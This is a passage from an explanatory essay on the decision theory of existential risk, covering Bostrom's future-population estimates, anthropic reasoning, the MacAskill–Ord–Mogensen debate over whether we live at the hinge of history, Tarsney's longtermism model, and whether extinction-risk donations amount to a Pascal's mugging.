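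Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people have inflated estimates of this kind. One mistake is to assume that surviving the present danger secures the whole future. If humanity instead faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last only about 100 more centuries. With a billion lives per century, that makes 10<sup>11</sup> future lives instead of 10<sup>16</sup>, so lowering this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> saves about 1,000 lives instead of 100 million.

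### What the rules do to the estimate

The leverage penalty may leave Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>30</sup> lives intact or eliminate it. About 10<sup>11</sup> people have lived so far. If another 10<sup>52</sup> are to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of the early ones is 10<sup>−41</sup>. Whether your evidence can overcome that improbability depends on the alternative hypothesis. If the alternative is that you are one of the later people, ordinary experience is enough evidence, as it was for a future of 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, because hardly anyone in a distant galaxy would have the experience of living on the early Earth.

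But the alternative may be that humanity dies out soon and there are no later people. You would have the same experiences in that case, so they can't help. The probability of the large future then falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10<sup>43</sup>, and Bostrom's reduction in risk is worth

10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>−43</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>−11</sup> lives.

This is the Doomsday Argument again, which relies on the self-sampling assumption. Under the self-indication assumption, the large future is weighted 10<sup>41</sup> times more heavily because it contains so many people, which cancels the penalty and restores the 10<sup>30</sup> lives. A disputed rule about observers changes the answer by 41 orders of magnitude. Someone who gives self-indication even a 1 per cent chance of being right and averages the two answers accordingly still gets 10<sup>28</sup> lives.

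How much the estimate shrinks depends on how wrong it could be. Suppose the acts you are choosing between typically save about one life, with the log-normal spread of the earlier example. If Bostrom's estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.7, its corrected value is about 10<sup>15</sup> lives. If it could easily be off by a factor of ten billion, as his multiplication was, the corrected value is 1.9 lives, hardly more than the 1.6 that an average act saves.

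The second assumption about error is much more realistic, but most of that error is in the estimate of a grant's effect on extinction risk, not in the size of the future. Astronomers know roughly how many stars there are, but nobody has measured whether a particular grant would lower the risk by 10<sup>−10</sup>, lower it by 10<sup>−20</sup> or raise it slightly. The prior is also questionable, because a record of what charities have achieved against disease contains no case in which anyone had the chance to save a whole species. Shrinkage therefore gives us good reason to distrust the claim that a grant lowers the risk by a stated amount, but much less reason to think that little is at stake.

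A probability threshold can give opposite answers depending on what we apply it to. If we ignore any chance below one in a million that our act will make the difference, reducing extinction risk by 10<sup>−20</sup> is worth nothing. Tail discounting instead ignores only the best and worst outcomes, up to a millionth of the total probability at each end. If extinction has a probability of a few per cent, then extinction, survival and Bostrom's 1 per cent chance of 10<sup>52</sup> lives are all likely enough to stay in the calculation. Moving 10<sup>−20</sup> of probability from extinction to survival still adds about 10<sup>30</sup> lives to the expected value.

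Under tail discounting, Bostrom's argument therefore succeeds and the mugger's fails, provided that the enormous future has more than a one in a million chance of happening. Someone who thinks it is less likely would have to repeat the calculation with a smaller future.

### Whether we live at an unusually influential time

Bostrom's multiplication assumes that people alive now can affect whether all those later people exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present the hinge of history because he thought humanity had to survive its most dangerous few centuries. William MacAskill, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), defends longtermism but doubts that we live at such a time. He compares times by asking which one a longtermist would prefer to send extra resources to, if the recipients had to spend them on direct work instead of investing them.

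Two common views imply that the answer is now. One is that we will soon create artificial intelligence powerful enough to fix civilisation's values permanently. The other is that the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will become very low if we survive.

MacAskill's main argument against both views starts with the prior probability that ours is the most influential century. Stars will stop forming naturally within about a trillion years. If civilisation has a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting that long, it can expect at least a million more centuries. Exactly one century is the most influential, so the prior that it is ours is about 1 in a million. Considering only the first tenth of that history, because early centuries have more people left to influence, raises the prior to just 1 in 100,000.

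People overcome priors this small every day. Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best one to a million. Once he has said so, most people would bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows that name. Hearing his name therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20 million to 1, or about 24 bits of evidence. Raising MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 to even odds takes only 17 bits.

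Commenters on Xu's post pointed out that this works because few people falsely give the name Mark Xu. If one person in 1,000 were an identity thief with a perfect forgery, a driving licence could not make you more than 99.9 per cent sure of someone's name. A stranger who introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister, would also arouse more suspicion than one who introduced himself as Mark Xu.

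MacAskill calls this difference fishiness. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, but we don't doubt the shuffle unless the cards come out in perfect order, which is much more likely if the pack was never shuffled. He thinks the belief that we live at the most influential time is fishy in the same way. We notice what is happening around us more than what will happen later, and people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technology. People who want more work on preventing extinction also have a motive to overstate the risk.

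He then estimates how strong the evidence could be. People at the hinge of history would presumably find signs of it, but so might people in 1 per cent of other centuries. He thinks that figure is conservative, since the early Christians, the Protestant reformers and those who lived through the world wars could all have thought they were at the hinge. The likelihood ratio is then 100 to 1, or less than 7 bits, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in 10, he would need a ratio of roughly 10,000 to 1, and he doesn't see how informal arguments about the future could be that strong. His own estimate, which also counts some general reasons for thinking our time unusual, is between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

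#### Ord's alternative

In a comment on the post, Toby Ord accepts that the evidence could not overcome such a prior, but thinks the prior is wrong. Extinction and a permanent choice of values can each happen only once, so if either happens early it can't happen later. Suppose each century has the same unknown chance of such an event, and every chance from zero to one is equally likely at the start. After n centuries without the event, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it happens in the next one. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the prior for this century is 1 in 2,002.

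Ord thinks we should count lives instead of years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century amounts to about a twentieth of human history so far, which gives a prior of about 1 in 20. He slightly prefers a different starting assumption, that very high and very low chances are more likely than middling ones, which gives 1 in 40.

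With evidence of 100 to 1, the choice of prior largely settles the matter:

| Prior for this century | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill) | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 in 2,002 (Ord, counting centuries) | 4.8 per cent |
| 1 in 40 (Ord, counting lives) | 72 per cent |
| 1 in 20 (Ord, counting lives) | 84 per cent |
| 10 per cent weight on 1 in 20, the rest on 1 in 100,000 | 33 per cent |

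The last row illustrates Ord's point that someone who averages the priors because they are unsure which to use ends up much closer to Ord's view than to MacAskill's.

MacAskill replies that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person who ever lived would have to give himself a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if he knew that billions would follow. The probabilities don't add up to 1 either. If there will be exactly three people, the rule gives a total probability of 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 3/4 that one of them is the most influential, although one of them must be. The answer also depends on whether we start counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution.

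Ord answers that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, or wherever we already know the total population. He uses it where an early event rules out a later one. He also objects that MacAskill's prior assumes how long we are likely to last, and so implies that extinction in the next century is almost impossible.

Ord and MacAskill are partly talking about different claims. One commenter illustrated the difference by comparing the first year in which anybody was called Steve, which probably came early, with the year that has the most Steves, which could come at any time. Ord's prior suits the question of whether extinction or a permanent choice of values will happen this century, and MacAskill's suits the question of whether any other century will offer better opportunities. A longtermist deciding whether to spend money now or save it needs to answer the second question. But the case for reducing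 extinction risk at all depends mostly on the first, and MacAskill says that even a 0.1 per cent chance of living at the hinge of history could be enough to justify a lot of that work.

#### Mogensen's reply

MacAskill (2020) turned the argument into an academic paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, in which he counts people instead of centuries. If a trillion trillion people are to come, the prior that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, or 10<sup>−18</sup>.

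Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that this builds a long future into the claim. Parfit meant that our survival is in doubt. If we knew that a trillion trillion people were still to come, preventing extinction would not be urgent. It makes more sense to say that the *expected* number of future people is enormous, and that changes the prior. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions. For any particular N, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/N, so the overall prior is the average of 1/N. MacAskill's reasoning would be right only if this equalled 1 divided by the average of N.

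The two can differ hugely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is the last, N is 7,700, so the average of 1/N is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than 10<sup>−18</sup>, and it comes almost entirely from the possibility that humanity is about to end.

This is a good correction, but it helps with only half of what believers in the hinge of history usually think. Mogensen's prior makes it easier to believe that we are in danger than that we will escape it, and these believers also expect that an enormous future will probably follow if we act wisely. MacAskill points to this combined claim in a note he added to his post in 2020. If we survive and a trillion trillion people follow, we will have been among the million most influential people ever, and averaging over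 shorter futures doesn't make that less surprising.

MacAskill's second argument is that people have tended to become more influential over time. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of the scale of the future and had moral beliefs we now deplore, so we would prefer that he had passed his resources on to us. Our successors may feel the same about us. Mogensen finds this trend odd, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. He suspects that it comes from the way MacAskill distinguishes spending from investment. For example, it isn't clear whether changing someone's values in a way that lasts for centuries counts as spending or investment.

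MacAskill's third argument is that our descendants would probably want to study the most influential period in history, so they might simulate it many times. Someone who seems to be living in that period is then more likely to be in a simulation, where preventing extinction would probably achieve much less. He is reluctant to rely on this, and thinks it more likely that the arguments for our living in that period are not very strong.

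### Tarsney's model

Even if we can affect the distant future, we may be unable to predict how. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether, as we look further ahead, the future's importance grows faster than our predictable influence on it shrinks. He compares spending a million dollars on a public health programme that provides 10,000 years of healthy life with spending it on research that slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

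The value of the research is

p × ∫ (v<sub>E</sub> + v<sub>S</sub> × n(t)) × e<sup>−rt</sup> dt,

where t is the number of years after 3022. The first factor, p, is the increase in the chance of survival until then. The terms in brackets are the value of civilisation in year t, on Earth and around the n(t) stars it has reached by then. The last factor is the chance that nothing has happened by year t to cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe would cancel it, and so would the rise of another civilisation that would have taken our place anyway. Such events occur at a rate of r per year.

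Tarsney mostly chooses values that make things hard for longtermists:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| p, for a million dollars | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| Value on Earth | 6 billion years of healthy life per year |
| Value around each settled star | 300 million years of healthy life per year |
| Speed of settlement | one tenth of the speed of light, starting in 3022 |
| Stars | 200 billion in our galaxy, 200 trillion in the surrounding supercluster |
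| End of the calculation | 10<sup>14</sup> years, when the last stars burn out |

He gets p by supposing that if humanity devoted all its labour for a thousand years to survival, it could raise its chances by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of those 10<sup>16</sup> hours of work, or 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> of the total, so the million dollars' share of the percentage point is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

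He is too uncertain about r to choose a single figure. The next table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the health programme's, first if humanity settles other stars and then if it never leaves the solar system. In the second case, he ends the calculation after 500 million years, when the Sun may have made the Earth uninhabitable.

| r, per year | With space settlement | Without it |
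|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 449 billion | 1.2 |

With settlement, the research is better if r is below about 0.000135 per year (roughly a 1.3 per cent risk per century). Without it, r has to be below about one in a million per century. Tarsney finds the first condition plausible but far from obvious. He considers the second extremely demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed that limit.

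The first column rises so steeply because settlers spread in all directions, which makes the number of stars they have reached grow with the cube of time. The integral of t<sup>3</sup> × e<sup>−rt</sup> is 6/r<sup>4</sup>, so dividing r by ten can multiply the value by 10,000. The value grows more slowly for a while once the settlers have filled our galaxy and have to cross the emptier space beyond.

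This steepness is also why small probabilities dominate. Suppose you are almost certain that r is 10<sup>−3</sup>, but allow one chance in a million that it is 10<sup>−6</sup>. The second possibility contributes 10<sup>−6</sup> × 47 million, so the research is worth 47 times as much as the health programme in expectation, even though you are almost certain that it is worth less than a thousandth as much. The chance that your money secures the long future that justifies spending it is 10<sup>−6</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, or 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup>.

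Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities. For others, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious, such as a low r.

His low value of p may be far too pessimistic. He cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that 100 billion dollars could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which gives a p of 10<sup>−7</sup> per million dollars, five million times his own. If p is only 10<sup>−10</sup> and the solar system holds a hundred times as much value as today, the research is better even without space settlement as long as r is below 0.006 per year.

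However, a sceptic about prediction could fairly object that the model starts too late, because it discounts for unforeseen events only from the year 3022 and assumes that we know how to improve our chances of reaching that date. Tarsney notes that p is a difference between two probabilities and so can be negative. Research on dangerous pathogens, for instance, might prevent one pandemic and cause another. If the chances of helping and of harming are nearly equal, p could be much closer to zero than any estimate based on hours of work, and it could be positive or negative.

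### Whether this is a Pascal's mugging

Critics often say that people who worry about extinction, including extinction caused by AI, have fallen for a Pascal's mugging. The two appeals do sound alike, because the mugger and the longtermist both argue that the number of lives at stake makes it worth giving money, even though the mugger admits that his story is almost certainly false and the longtermist admits that your donation will almost certainly make no difference.

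Yudkowsky rejects the comparison to Pascal's wager. He argues, as in the case of the atomic bomb, that high stakes don't imply a low probability. In any large effort that will either succeed or fail, one more dollar has only a small chance of changing the outcome. He thinks the comparison would hold only if the *whole* effort had a tiny chance of success and people used the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

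Few forecasters who have considered the risk of extinction think it is tiny. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put it at 1 per cent by 2100 and experts put it at 6 per cent. In a 2008 survey that Tarsney cites, participants at a workshop on catastrophic risks gave a median of 19 per cent, though there were only 19 of them and they had presumably come because the subject worried them. These figures may all be wrong, but they would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude for the risk to be as improbable as the mugger keeping his promise.

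Someone might think AI quite likely to cause extinction and also think that no research can prevent it. Yudkowsky's reply therefore needs a reasonable chance that the combined effort works, which is harder to establish than the danger. For biotechnology, Tarsney cites estimates that the risk of extinction this century is between 1.6 in a million and 2 per cent, and that 250 billion dollars could reduce it by at least a hundredth of its size. A million dollars would then lower the risk by between 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

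Whether such a donation needs an astronomical future to justify it depends on this last probability. By GiveWell's figures, a million dollars spent on vitamin A supplements saves about 333 lives. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, and ignore everyone who might come later:

| Reduction in risk per million dollars | Present lives saved | Total lives at stake needed to match 333 |
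|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−7</sup> (Todd) | 800 | 3.3 billion |
| 8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> (biotechnology, high) | 6.4 | 420 billion |
| 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> (biotechnology, low) | 0.0005 | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> (Tarsney) | 0.00016 | 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

By Todd's estimate, preventing extinction is a better buy than vitamin A even for a donor who cares only about people alive today. By Tarsney's estimate, it is a better buy only if the number of lives at stake is at least slightly higher than Bostrom's cautious figure of 10<sup>16</sup>. A critic who says that a donor relying on Todd's estimate and one relying on Tarsney's make the same mistake is mainly disagreeing with the first donor about how much good the money does.

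Refusing to act on small probabilities would also rule out much ordinary behaviour. A voter might have a one in ten million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and a seat belt is very unlikely to save your life on any one car journey. Similarly, if spending 70 billion dollars in grants of 7,000 dollars would certainly prevent extinction, each grant would account for one ten-millionth of that success. A rule that forbids the grants because each share is so small would also forbid voting.

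This comparison is a reason not to reject the grants with a crude probability threshold, but it doesn't show that they work. We can estimate from accident records how often seat belts save lives, and we know that every election has a winner, but we have no record of averted extinctions. If the 70 billion dollars had only a one in a billion chance of achieving anything, each grant's share of that chance would be 10<sup>−16</sup>, and the comparison with voting would no longer make it look like an ordinary risk.

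The charge becomes harder to answer once we consider every possible outcome of each act. A donation to a malaria charity might also affect the risk of extinction, since a child it saves could grow up to prevent a war or start one. If the donation reduces that risk by even a thousandth as much as research does, research is only about a thousand times better, whether the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> people or 10<sup>52</sup>. The comparison then depends on the ratio between two tiny effects, and nobody knows its size or can be confident of its sign.

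The same donation might also please a being who can create a googolplex of lives, and under a complexity prior, the value of such outcomes grows faster than their probability shrinks. A longtermist who thinks that extinction is a serious risk, and that a programme has a fair chance of reducing it, can leave out these stranger possibilities for the same reasons as anyone else. But a longtermist who defends a grant by saying that *any* chance of saving 10<sup>52</sup> lives is enough can't object to giving the money to the mugger instead, since he offers a googolplex.
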